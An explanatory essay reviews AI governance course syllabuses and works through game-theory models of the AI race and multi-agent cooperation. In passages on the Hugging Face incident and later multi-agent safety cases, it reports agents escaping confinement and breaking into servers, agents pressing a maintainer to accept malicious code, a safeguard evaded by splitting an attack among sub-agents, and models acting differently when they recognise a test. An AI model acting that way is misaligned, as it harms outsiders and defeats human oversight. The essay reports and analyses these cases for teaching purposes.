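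Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that such threats would keep the peace as nuclear deterrence did. Nuclear retaliation responds to an unmistakable attack, but sabotage would have to happen while the rival was still training a model that might not turn out to be dangerous. If states can't tell how close a rival is, *p* falls. If the rival spreads its computers over many sites and keeps copies of its models, *s* falls. A state may also hesitate to bomb another's data centre because doing so could start a war, and a threat that nobody expects to be carried out deters very little. A state that did attack on poor information could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

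The third reading is *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025) by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Toner borrows a distinction between dynamism, or trust in open-ended experiment and competition, and stasis, or trust in central control. She worries that many plans for making AI safe, including plans to limit advanced systems to a few closely watched developers, lead towards stasis and could leave too much power in a few hands. The developers' table treats every step away from racing as an improvement, so it leaves out the danger she sees in some ways of ending the race. The only optional reading, *The Intelligence Age* (2024) by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an optimistic essay about what AI could bring.

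### The Hugging Face incident and pacing

By September, BlueDot Impact had replaced "Steering the race to AGI" with two sessions, "Competition and coordination problems" and "Responding to the Hugging Face incident". The new list doesn't include readings or durations for them. "Coordination problems" is closer to the language of collective action than the old title was, which suggests that participants now meet the idea by name in the first unit. The title doesn't show whether they also work through a game.

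In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their confinement and broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as Toner (2026) recounted in Fortune. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and OpenAI didn't find out until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

The session's place in a unit on the race suggests that BlueDot treats the incident partly as a product of competition. The evidence that competition contributed is indirect. Toner writes that AI developers had long expected something like the incident, which means they carried on despite a known danger. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, but each company might also have carried on because it underestimated the risk or thought its own safeguards were good enough. To tell these explanations apart, investigators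 would need records of why OpenAI ran the test when and how it did.

The incident is better evidence for two other ideas. The first is that a race harms outsiders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to replace its credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and report the break-in to the police. The developers' table leaves out such companies, so even the outcome that is best for both developers could be bad for others. The second is multi-agent risk, the harm that arises when several AI systems interact, since hundreds of agents acted together in the incident. BlueDot has touched on this subject elsewhere, by hosting a course on cooperative AI and assigning a reading on multi-agent risk in its Technical AI Safety course.

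Unit 4 of the September syllabus also has a session called "Pacing and alternative strategies", followed by one called "Examining the objections". Pacing means controlling how fast developers build more capable systems, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. In March the same unit was built around layers of defence, with 30 minutes on preventing dangerous training, 50 on constraining dangerous capabilities and 30 on withstanding dangerous actions.

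### Race conditions and concentrated power

BlueDot covers the race in most detail in its newer governance course, Frontier AI Governance, which takes around 40 hours (BlueDot Impact, *Frontier AI Governance*). The fourth of its six units is called "Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit". The unit has two sessions of readings, of 140 and 80 minutes, and a one-hour exercise on governance under acceleration, according to a syllabus saved in August 2026 (BlueDot Impact, *The Proposal Landscape*). That comes to four hours and 40 minutes, about six times as long as the race session that AGI Strategy had in March.

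Much of that time goes to concentrated power. The longer session in BlueDot Impact's *Race Conditions, Power Concentration and Governance in the Limit* has four readings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about the decisions societies would face if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years. *Superintelligence Strategy* is Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for deterrence through sabotage. *AI-Enabled Coups* and *Extreme Power Concentration* are about small groups using AI to take control. Only *Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about rivalry between states.

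In the April 2026 copies of BlueDot's courses, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage was in Frontier AI Governance, and the RAND reply was in the race session of AGI Strategy. BlueDot doesn't require participants to take AGI Strategy first, so they could study the proposal without encountering the objections, unless another participant or the facilitator raised them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why BlueDot might teach racing alongside concentration of power. Until now, anyone seizing a country has needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI systems able to do those people's work could remove this check, especially if the systems were loyal to one leader or if one small group had sole access to the best of them. A government that ended a race by merging all the developers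 into one project would solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a single developer has no rival to fear. But it would also concentrate access to the best systems in the way they warn about. A participant who had studied only one of these risks would therefore probably recommend a policy that makes the other worse.

The session "Reframing the debate" includes *ASI existential risk: reconsidering alignment as a goal* (2025) by the scientist Michael Nielsen. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Nielsen argues that the main danger is the power that a deep understanding of the world would give to anyone who had it, whether or not the AI systems obeyed their users. He also points out that work on making systems obedient makes them better products, which brings in customers and investment and so accelerates development. If he is right, some safety research speeds up the race it is supposed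 to make less dangerous, though how much depends on whether the companies would have found ways to make their products obedient anyway.

The unit has changed quickly. On 11 March 2026, a saved syllabus for BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* listed "Reframing the debate" as the unit's only session. A day earlier, BlueDot Impact required *Which Future?* for that session and listed Nielsen's essay as optional. By July, it had made Nielsen's essay required and *Which Future?* optional, and had added Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) to the optional list. Christiano's essay had been required reading in Ngo's alignment curriculum four years earlier.

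In Unit 5 of BlueDot Impact's *Contested Questions in AI Governance*, participants consider whether anyone should slow frontier AI development and, if so, who should do it and when. The seven readings on that question take sharply different positions. One is a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that a pause would push development towards less careful countries, deprive safety researchers of the stronger models they need to study, and end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it was lifted.

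Another of the seven readings explains version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under this version Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition shows that the company expects a pause to put it at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on, which fits both of the games in BlueDot's old week 6 reading. A company in an assurance game would pause if it were confident that its rivals would pause too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on even then. Anthropic's condition depends on its lead, not on its rivals' promises, so it doesn't settle which game the company thinks it is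 in.

In August, BlueDot still had three of the unit's five questions marked as work in progress, including one on the prospects for international AI governance.

### Incentives without payoff tables

BlueDot's participants learn from essays about real companies and states that competition pushes developers to cut corners. No session title in the 2026 syllabuses mentions game theory, and the known readings on racing use arguments about incentives rather than payoff tables. The old week 6 reading named two games, and Grace considered how the payoffs might change, but both covered game theory in much less depth than Hendrycks's textbook. Facilitators may draw a payoff table in discussion, and an unlisted reading in the September version may include one.

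Without the formal theory, someone who has learned that governments should change the incentives can't say how large a change is enough. In Hendrycks's example of Alice and Bob, the penalty removed only the smaller of two temptations, so both could still confess. A participant who knew only the general lesson would expect the penalty to work. A regulator can also use the distinction between the two games to judge whether inspections might be enough or fines are needed.

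The payoffs in a table are invented, but a student who learns the prisoner's dilemma first may assume that AI companies are in one. The essays by Samuel, Toner and the RAND researchers discuss what particular companies and governments have done or might do. The tables lack this kind of evidence, which could show whether their numbers are right.

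## Is the AI race really a prisoner's dilemma?

The two developers in the payoff table are in a prisoner's dilemma because racing against a careful rival has a payoff of 4, while mutual care has a payoff of only 3. A course that calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that ordering. But a company that races may cause a disaster that harms the company too.

Suppose that racing carries a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster, whether one company races or both do, and that a disaster gives each company a payoff of −11. A company that races alone then has an expected payoff of 2.5 instead of 4 (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 11). The other payoffs fall in the same way whenever at least one company races.

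| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −0.2, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |

The best reply to care is now care, because 3 is greater than 2.5, and the best reply to racing is still racing, because 0.7 is greater than −0.2, so there are two equilibria. This is the assurance game from BlueDot's old governance course, also called a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter who expects the other to run off after a rabbit does better to chase rabbits too.

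With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds one in fifteen, or about 7 per cent. Inspections that reassure both companies can then be enough, so trust matters more than punishment. At a 10 per cent risk, A should be careful if it is more than 64 per cent sure that B will be, and at a 20 per cent risk the threshold falls to 29 per cent.

But if B is already racing, a more dangerous race gives A a reason to be careful only if a second racer adds much to the danger. Otherwise A faces about the same danger either way, so it may as well try to win. If the risk were 10 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two, A would get −0.6 by joining the race and −0.2 by staying out. It would then be careful whatever B did, and neither company would race. Much of the argument over the AI race depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

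### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, largely began the formal study of the AI race. In its model, teams choose how careful to be on a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

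The result depends on the number of teams, *n*; their enmity, *e*, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster; and *μ*, which measures how much skill varies between teams. When nobody knows how skilled anyone is, a team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, but it also makes its own victory, which has a 1/*n* chance of happening, more dangerous. These effects balance when safety equals *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

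With *μ* at 1 and complete enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose complete safety without any treaty or inspector, while five still run a 60 per cent risk. So rivalry doesn't always lead to recklessness in this model, and reducing hostility can help as much as a penalty.

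Armstrong and colleagues also found that giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster too, but extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

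The model's teams choose only how carefully to build, so it can't show whether any of them would agree to stop. Later researchers gave the players the option to stop.

### The condition in RAND's model

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two states that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one state builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still wins the race with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either state accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system or a war between great powers.

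If both states keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of coming first. A state that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain of 0.5 − *x*, and each extra point of probability is worth the difference between the two prizes. It also brings the shared cost on itself. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the cost is larger than the gain, the RAND researchers call the game a coordination game, and it has the same two equilibria as the stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, accelerating alone is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 before the cost.

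| What the state does | Its payoff if *c* = 1 | Its payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Keeps to the baseline, as does its rival | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates, as does its rival | 5 | 3 |
| Keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

At a cost of 1, accelerating is always better. At a cost of 3, a state should keep to the baseline pace if it trusts its rival to do the same. In both columns, a state whose rival accelerates gains 2 by accelerating too, because it bears the cost either way. The report's title therefore names only one of the two games the report describes. The report acknowledges that the cost might be higher when both states accelerate, which would change the result. In the right-hand column, if that cost were above 5, the baseline pace would be best whatever the rival did.

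The researchers also let the states choose again in each round until somebody builds AGI. Repetition supports cooperation less well here than in the textbook's games, because the arrival of AGI ends the game and any chance to punish cheating. In the left-hand column, if each state commits to one pace for good and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, two careful states will stay careful as long as care earns each of them about 0.11 points more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50 per cent chance, care must earn each of them 1 point more. If the RAND researchers are right, an agreement is easier to keep while AGI seems far away.

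That is a demanding condition, since companies that release products faster usually earn more in the meantime. The threat of punishment makes it easier to meet. If both states will accelerate permanently once either cheats, and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, mutual care only has to earn more per round than mutual acceleration. But a state can punish only the cheating it detects, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification.

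Their advice seems to clash with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge raises the danger, but the teams in that model can't make agreements, so they learn only how close their competitors are. States with a treaty also learn whether the other parties are complying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Koh that supports the RAND view. In that model, two firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. An inspector who could check a rival's conduct without revealing how advanced its systems are would avoid the conflict between the advice and the earlier finding, but the two kinds of information are hard to separate.

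### Why a firm might race at a loss

Even if few states are racing, the number of companies may grow. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

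They also find that the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative above a critical market size, but firms keep racing anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, that a catastrophe would be worth −200 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Building AGI is then worth −20 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), and every firm would rather that nobody built it. But if five equal firms are racing, each can expect −68 by staying in (0.6 × 100 ÷ 5 − 0.4 × 200) and −80 by leaving while the others continue. A firm would leave only if its departure made the others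 noticeably safer, for example by cutting the risk to 33 per cent, which would make leaving worth −66.

In this model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals would keep racing whatever it did. Making the commitment convincing is difficult, since any company can announce that it puts safety first.

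Which remedies work also depends on the number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then pursue both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less safe. Mergers would reduce the danger in the model, but the model leaves out the concentration of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

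### The case for staying ahead

Most people who want their country to race accept that AI is dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind their view: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing also share Nora Belrose's objection to a pause, that safety researchers need powerful systems to study.

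Some writers think the comparison with nuclear weapons makes agreement look easier than it is. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rivals can retaliate if it does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash at length, who argues that neither is true of AGI, and that if one side secretly builds a system that works, the other has already lost. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects any arms control agreement to be unstable because a country could break out of it so easily.

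According to the essay, losing the race can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however terrible losing is. If neither side builds, each gets zero. Building alone is worth less than zero once the chance of catastrophe passes a threshold, which depends only on how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Ash puts the threshold above 50 per cent, which would follow only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

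The essay's author is right about the threshold, but the fear of losing still affects how much the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and there is a 20 per cent chance of it. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad as that, it needs to be more than 71 per cent sure. Ash and Aschenbrenner can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt but still doubt that two hostile governments will ever reach the better equilibrium. Their doubts about verification have some expert support. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian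 uses.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is worse and winning less valuable than supporters of racing think. They list five kinds of catastrophe, including misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human control, and point out that making AI systems obedient would by itself remove only one of them. Racing also undermines the research that is supposed to make it safe. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a system fails them, and if development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems.

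They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could close a large one by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. That makes the fourth assumption, about what other countries will do, more important. In 2025, they argued that China and the United States were not yet in a race to AGI, and that a country that starts racing may persuade its rival to do the same.

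They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for lone restraint. The dangers lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, and the doubts about dominance lower the payoff for racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, racing now ties with restraint if the rival holds back and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. For their argument to work, the payoff for racing alone must be below 3, or there must be a way to make the rival's restraint nearly certain. They rely mainly on international agreements with verification and enforcement, and they note that a catastrophe such as human extinction may be far worse than their table implies.

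The best argument for racing is that the rival may race anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race has started, the size of the catastrophe stops mattering, because it lowers a player's payoff whether they wait or deploy. He calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The two models agree more than they seem to, because the RAND researchers ask whether two states will start to race, while Tan assumes the rival is already accelerating, as in the part of the developers' table where B races.

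Tan's result depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whatever the second player does. It also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's gains. Liability falls on the deployer alone, so it doesn't cancel out, but it would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe, which no company could pay if the catastrophe were global. Sharing the gains looks more practical because the winner could still pay.

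Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose the threat of sabotage as an alternative to both racing for dominance and voluntary restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, instead starts with a simple game in which sabotage is the problem. The United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. When he adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, cooperation can become possible. Sabotage might also only delay the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that rivals could attack.

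### What the simplest game leaves out

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes the race the way a short course might: every company invests less in safety than it would prefer, and none improves its position. That description fits a prisoner's dilemma and the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt equally well. A student who knows only the prisoner's dilemma may dismiss an inspection scheme that would have been enough to prevent a race. If that student advises a government, the advice could also help start a race, because in a stag hunt a country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too.

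Such a student also has little use for evidence about danger, because in the developers' original table no accident report changes what either company should do. In RAND's model, a shared belief that the harm would be severe can turn the dilemma into a game that two states can solve. Tan, however, expects small disasters to change nothing once a race is under way. Participants in BlueDot's introductory course now discuss the Hugging Face break-in in the unit on the race. Those who know both games can ask whether the incident made the companies more afraid of racing, and whether each company knows that its rivals are more afraid too.

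## What does the Cooperative AI Foundation's course teach?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, offers a course in which most of the players are AI systems, rather than the companies and states of the race models. The course's premise is that well-behaved systems can still produce a bad result together. Two buying agents might each serve their own customer faithfully and leave both customers worse off, just as both developers in the payoff table end up with 2 points when they could have had 3.

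### Two editions

The Foundation first published the course on BlueDot Impact's website. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cooperative AI Course* (2024), a September 2024 entry in a directory of technology projects, lists eight sessions. Three were optional background on game theory, machine learning, and AI safety, ethics and governance. BlueDot Impact listed the background sessions at three hours and 50 minutes and the five core sessions at eight hours and 50 minutes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* described the material as still under development.

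BlueDot Impact's optional session, *Game Theory Background*, briefly introduced the subject. The prisoner's dilemma was among the main items, while the stag hunt was an extra. A participant could easily have skipped the stag hunt and so missed the case in which trust alone is enough to stop a race.

The Foundation now publishes a longer edition on its own site. It also runs the course with discussion groups, most recently from 6 July to 28 August 2026, according to its current *Introduction to Cooperative AI*. Participants spend four and a half to five and a half hours a week on the course, including a 90-minute discussion led by someone who works in the field. The Foundation expects little prior knowledge, and past participants include a freelance journalist and a lecturer in computer science. Labels beside the harder items direct readers to background material, according to the Foundation's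 *How to Engage with the Curriculum*. That material, which includes game theory and machine learning, is now in the Foundation's *Appendix*.

| Section of the current edition | Required time | Closest core session in the earlier edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is Cooperative AI? | 1 h 35 min | What it is and why it matters, 1 h 40 min |
| 2. Mixed Motive Settings | 2 h | None |
| 3. Large and Complex Systems of Agents | 3 h 45 min | None |
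| 4. Cooperative Agents | 4 h 30 min | Capabilities and dispositions, 2 h |
| 5. Cooperative Infrastructure | 4 h 30 min | Norms and institutions, 1 h 40 min |
| 6. AI for Human Cooperation | 3 h 30 min | Improving human cooperation, 1 h 50 min |
| 7. Back-fire Risks | 3 h 15 min | Differential progress, 1 h 40 min |
| 8. Prioritisation | 4 h 15 min | None |

The current sections add up to 27 hours and 20 minutes, about three times the old core. Much of the increase comes from counting exercises, which BlueDot's timings left out. In section 2, exercises take about 75 of the 124 required minutes. The readings are also shorter. Participants in BlueDot Impact's *Cooperative Intelligence* had two hours for five resources, including a survey of how agents model one another, whereas the Foundation now often assigns only a paper's abstract and introduction.

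### Why the course concentrates on mixed motives

Section 1, *What is Cooperative AI?*, introduces the claim that alignment may not be enough when many systems interact. It also distinguishes cooperative capabilities from cooperative dispositions. An agent's ability to make a binding promise is a capability, and its tendency to make or keep such promises is a disposition.

The second section, *Mixed Motive Settings*, sorts interactions into three types. In a fully cooperative setting, whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the others, as with a firm's robots moving stock around its warehouse. In a fully competitive setting, one agent's gain is always a loss for the others, as in chess. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The two developers are in a mixed-motive setting because each prefers mutual care to mutual racing but would most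 like to race alone.

The Foundation concentrates on mixed motives partly because almost every human interaction involves them, even within a family or a sports team. It also expects companies to solve fully cooperative problems anyway, since a warehouse owner will pay for robots that work well together. Companies have less reason to fix problems whose harms fall partly on other people.

The Foundation argues that developers have a reason not to build friendly, altruistic agents, because they can earn more from agents that bargain well and resist exploitation. In the section on cooperative agents, it asks participants whether they would choose an assistant that always puts the common good first or one that protects their own interests, and it expects most to choose the second. A 15-minute extract from Hendrycks's paper on natural selection gives further reasons to expect more selfish agents.

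Participants test this reply on a real case, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office under the name Claudius. They read Anthropic's account and consider what type of setting Claudius was in, which of its behaviours were unusual for that setting, and how training it to do better would change it.

The shop is a mixed-motive setting because buyer and seller both gain from a sale but disagree about the price. Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and a customer would pay up to $5. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain is always $3. If an accommodating shopkeeper agent sells the snack for $1.50, the shop loses 50 cents and the customer gains $3.50. The combined gain is still $3, but the shop's owner will want a tougher agent. If training produces one that holds out for $4.50, and the customer sends an agent that refuses to pay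 more than $2.50, there is no sale and neither side gains anything. Each owner has improved their own agent, but both are worse off than they would be if the two agents were softer.

One shop isn't enough to show that this will happen widely, and the Foundation says that current language models are accommodating and not very strategic. That may be out of date, because the Foundation wrote at least part of the course before 2026. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), its research strategist, Will Anderson, described three recent cases in which several agents acted together. One was the Hugging Face break-in. In another, Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. In the third, a hacking group divided its attack among sub-agents to get round a model's safeguards. Anderson concludes that safety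 in individual agents often doesn't carry over to a group. But these agents harmed outsiders by working together, whereas the two hagglers failed to cooperate with each other. The incidents are better evidence for the course's warnings about harmful cooperation than for its prediction of selfish bargaining.

### When there are too many agents for game theory

Game theory suits a few agents whose choices each matter a great deal. In the course's third section, *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends complex systems theory for very large numbers of interactions, each of which may matter little. This theory studies patterns that arise from many interacting parts and that no single part has. The section's longest reading is an hour and 20 minutes of extracts from the multi-agent risks report by Hammond and colleagues.

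A feedback loop among trading agents shows why the number matters. Suppose 50 agents hold a share priced at 100. Each will sell if the price falls to its own limit, and the limits are 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 50. Bad news lowers the price to 99, so the first agent sells. If each sale lowers the price by 1, each sale triggers the next, and the price falls to 49. If each sale lowers the price by only 0.9, the price stops at 98.1, above the second agent's limit. Every agent follows the same sensible rule in both cases, so looking for one that chose badly explains little.

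This protection can fail when agents are similar. If all 50 are copies of one model with a limit of 99, they sell together, and the price drops to 54 even if each sale lowers it by only 0.9. The Foundation calls such shared weaknesses correlated failures, and considers them an urgent research topic because agents may learn from data that other agents produce.

In one exercise, participants take a disaster such as the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and propose three measures that could have limited the damage. With the 50 traders, halting trading whenever the price fell to 95 would stop the first collapse after four sales. The next agent would still sell as soon as trading resumed, unless a buyer had appeared or someone had changed its instructions. Spreading the agents across several models would reduce the danger of identical limits, and an inspector who could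 see the limits in advance might notice that they were dangerously close together.

### What counts as a cooperative agent?

The field's early agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), listed four things cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't turn these into a formal definition of a cooperative agent. In *Cooperative Agents*, the fourth section of its course, it calls the definition an open research question. Participants draft their own definition and revise it partway through the section, before they reach the material on how agents learn and are trained. They also write rules that would encourage an agent to cooperate, as part of a "constitution", a set of written principles that developers use to train a model.

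Between the two drafts, participants spend an hour on the Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a list by Cecilia Tilli, an associate director there. Tilli groups 27 properties under five headings, which cover an agent's motives, its understanding of itself and others, its communication, its attitude to norms and its strategic skill. The effect of a property depends on the agent's other properties and on where the agent is used, so she doesn't sort the properties into good and bad. The list includes altruism as well as skill at deception and at making threats.

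One of the properties is how much an agent discounts later rewards. In the developers' table, a truce could last if the chance of another round was above one half, assuming a point later was worth as much as a point now. If an agent values each round's points at only 80 per cent of the previous round's, the chance must be above 62.5 per cent. If it values them at half, no chance is high enough, and the threat of future punishment can't hold it to the truce. A buyer who wanted a cooperative agent would therefore need to know how much it discounts later rewards, as well as whether it is kind.

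Tilli prefers to test properties one at a time instead of watching language models play the prisoner's dilemma. The game is too simple to predict behaviour in richer settings, and it probably appears in the models' training data. Small changes in wording can alter what models do, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A model may also cooperate only because it is bad at strategy, and she warns that people could mistake this for evidence that it is safe. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the argument, adds that some properties appear only when agents interact, so testing one agent alone will miss them.

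The Foundation also covers ways of training agents to cooperate, such as making them dislike unequal results. In the developers' table, suppose an agent subtracts half a point for every point of difference between the two payoffs. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 (4 − 1.5) instead of 4, while mutual care is still worth 3 and mutual racing 2. Two such agents are in a stag hunt, and can be careful if they trust each other.

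Participants then consider why AI companies would avoid this training without outside pressure. The trained agent gives up a point in money whenever it meets a careful counterpart, and customers may prefer a rival's agent that takes the point. Every company might welcome a market of fair-minded agents but not want to be the first to sell one. The remedy for a collective action problem among agents therefore faces another among the companies that make them.

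### Teaching an opponent what to do

Many agents keep learning after release, so the agents they deal with can influence them in a new way. Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on what another agent learns. The Foundation explains it with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together but can't talk beforehand. Ana prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather go together than apart. Ana's payoff comes first.

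| | Ben picks Bach | Ben picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana picks Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose first that Ana always picks Bach. An ordinary learning program playing as Ben would try both choices many times and keep the one that earns more. Stravinsky always earns 0 and Bach always earns 1, so it would settle on Bach, which is a best reply to Ana's choice.

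Now suppose that Ana is a learning program too, and Ben knows it. He picks Stravinsky every time, so Ana gets 0 when she tries Bach and 1 when she tries Stravinsky. She never gets the 2 points that Bach would earn her if Ben picked it too. A program that repeats whatever has earned it points will drift towards Stravinsky, and Ben will then get 2 points every round, so always picking Stravinsky is a best reply to the way Ana learns.

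Suppose they play 100 rounds and Ana takes 20 to give up on Bach. Ben scores nothing in those 20 rounds and 160 points in the rest, compared with 100 if he had gone along with Bach throughout. Ana scores 80 instead of 200. Ben's skill shifts points to him but lowers their combined score from 300 to 240. If they had played only 30 rounds, he would have scored 20, less than the 30 he would have got by going along with Bach.

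The same skill can also help both players. Suppose company B copies whatever company A did in the previous round, and A learns as it plays. Over many rounds, A earns 3 a round by always being careful, about 2 by always racing and 2.5 by alternating. If A learns from long stretches of play, it will learn to be careful. If it looks only at the current round, racing always scores higher, and A may never notice that B is reacting. The Foundation therefore sees opponent shaping as a possible way to get agents that someone else designed to cooperate, provided it works on far more complex systems.

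Participants also consider what happens when both players try to shape each other. If Ana tries to teach Ben to like Bach while he tries to teach her to like Stravinsky, each waits for the other to learn, and both get 0 until one gives up. Thinking further ahead doesn't obviously help, since each can also try to predict the other's prediction.

### Changing the rules around the agents

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, Section 5, *Cooperative Infrastructure*, covers remedies outside the agents, such as laws, reputation and shared norms. Someone who controls the environment can set rules that make cooperation worthwhile, which economists call mechanism design. Group members can also punish rule-breakers themselves. The Foundation compares both methods with opponent shaping because all three change what agents learn to do. Opponent shaping needs the least control, since the shaper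 can use only its own moves.

One reading is about formal contracts between agents. Suppose the companies in the developers' table sign a contract requiring any company that races against a careful rival to pay that rival 2 points. Racing alone now earns 2 and being careful alone earns 3, so being careful is the best choice whatever the other company does. No regulator has to know the right fine, but somebody must be able to detect racing and collect the payment. The Foundation warns that such solutions need an authority, which may have little interest in promoting cooperation. It asks participants to examine social media companies, which set the rules on their own platforms.

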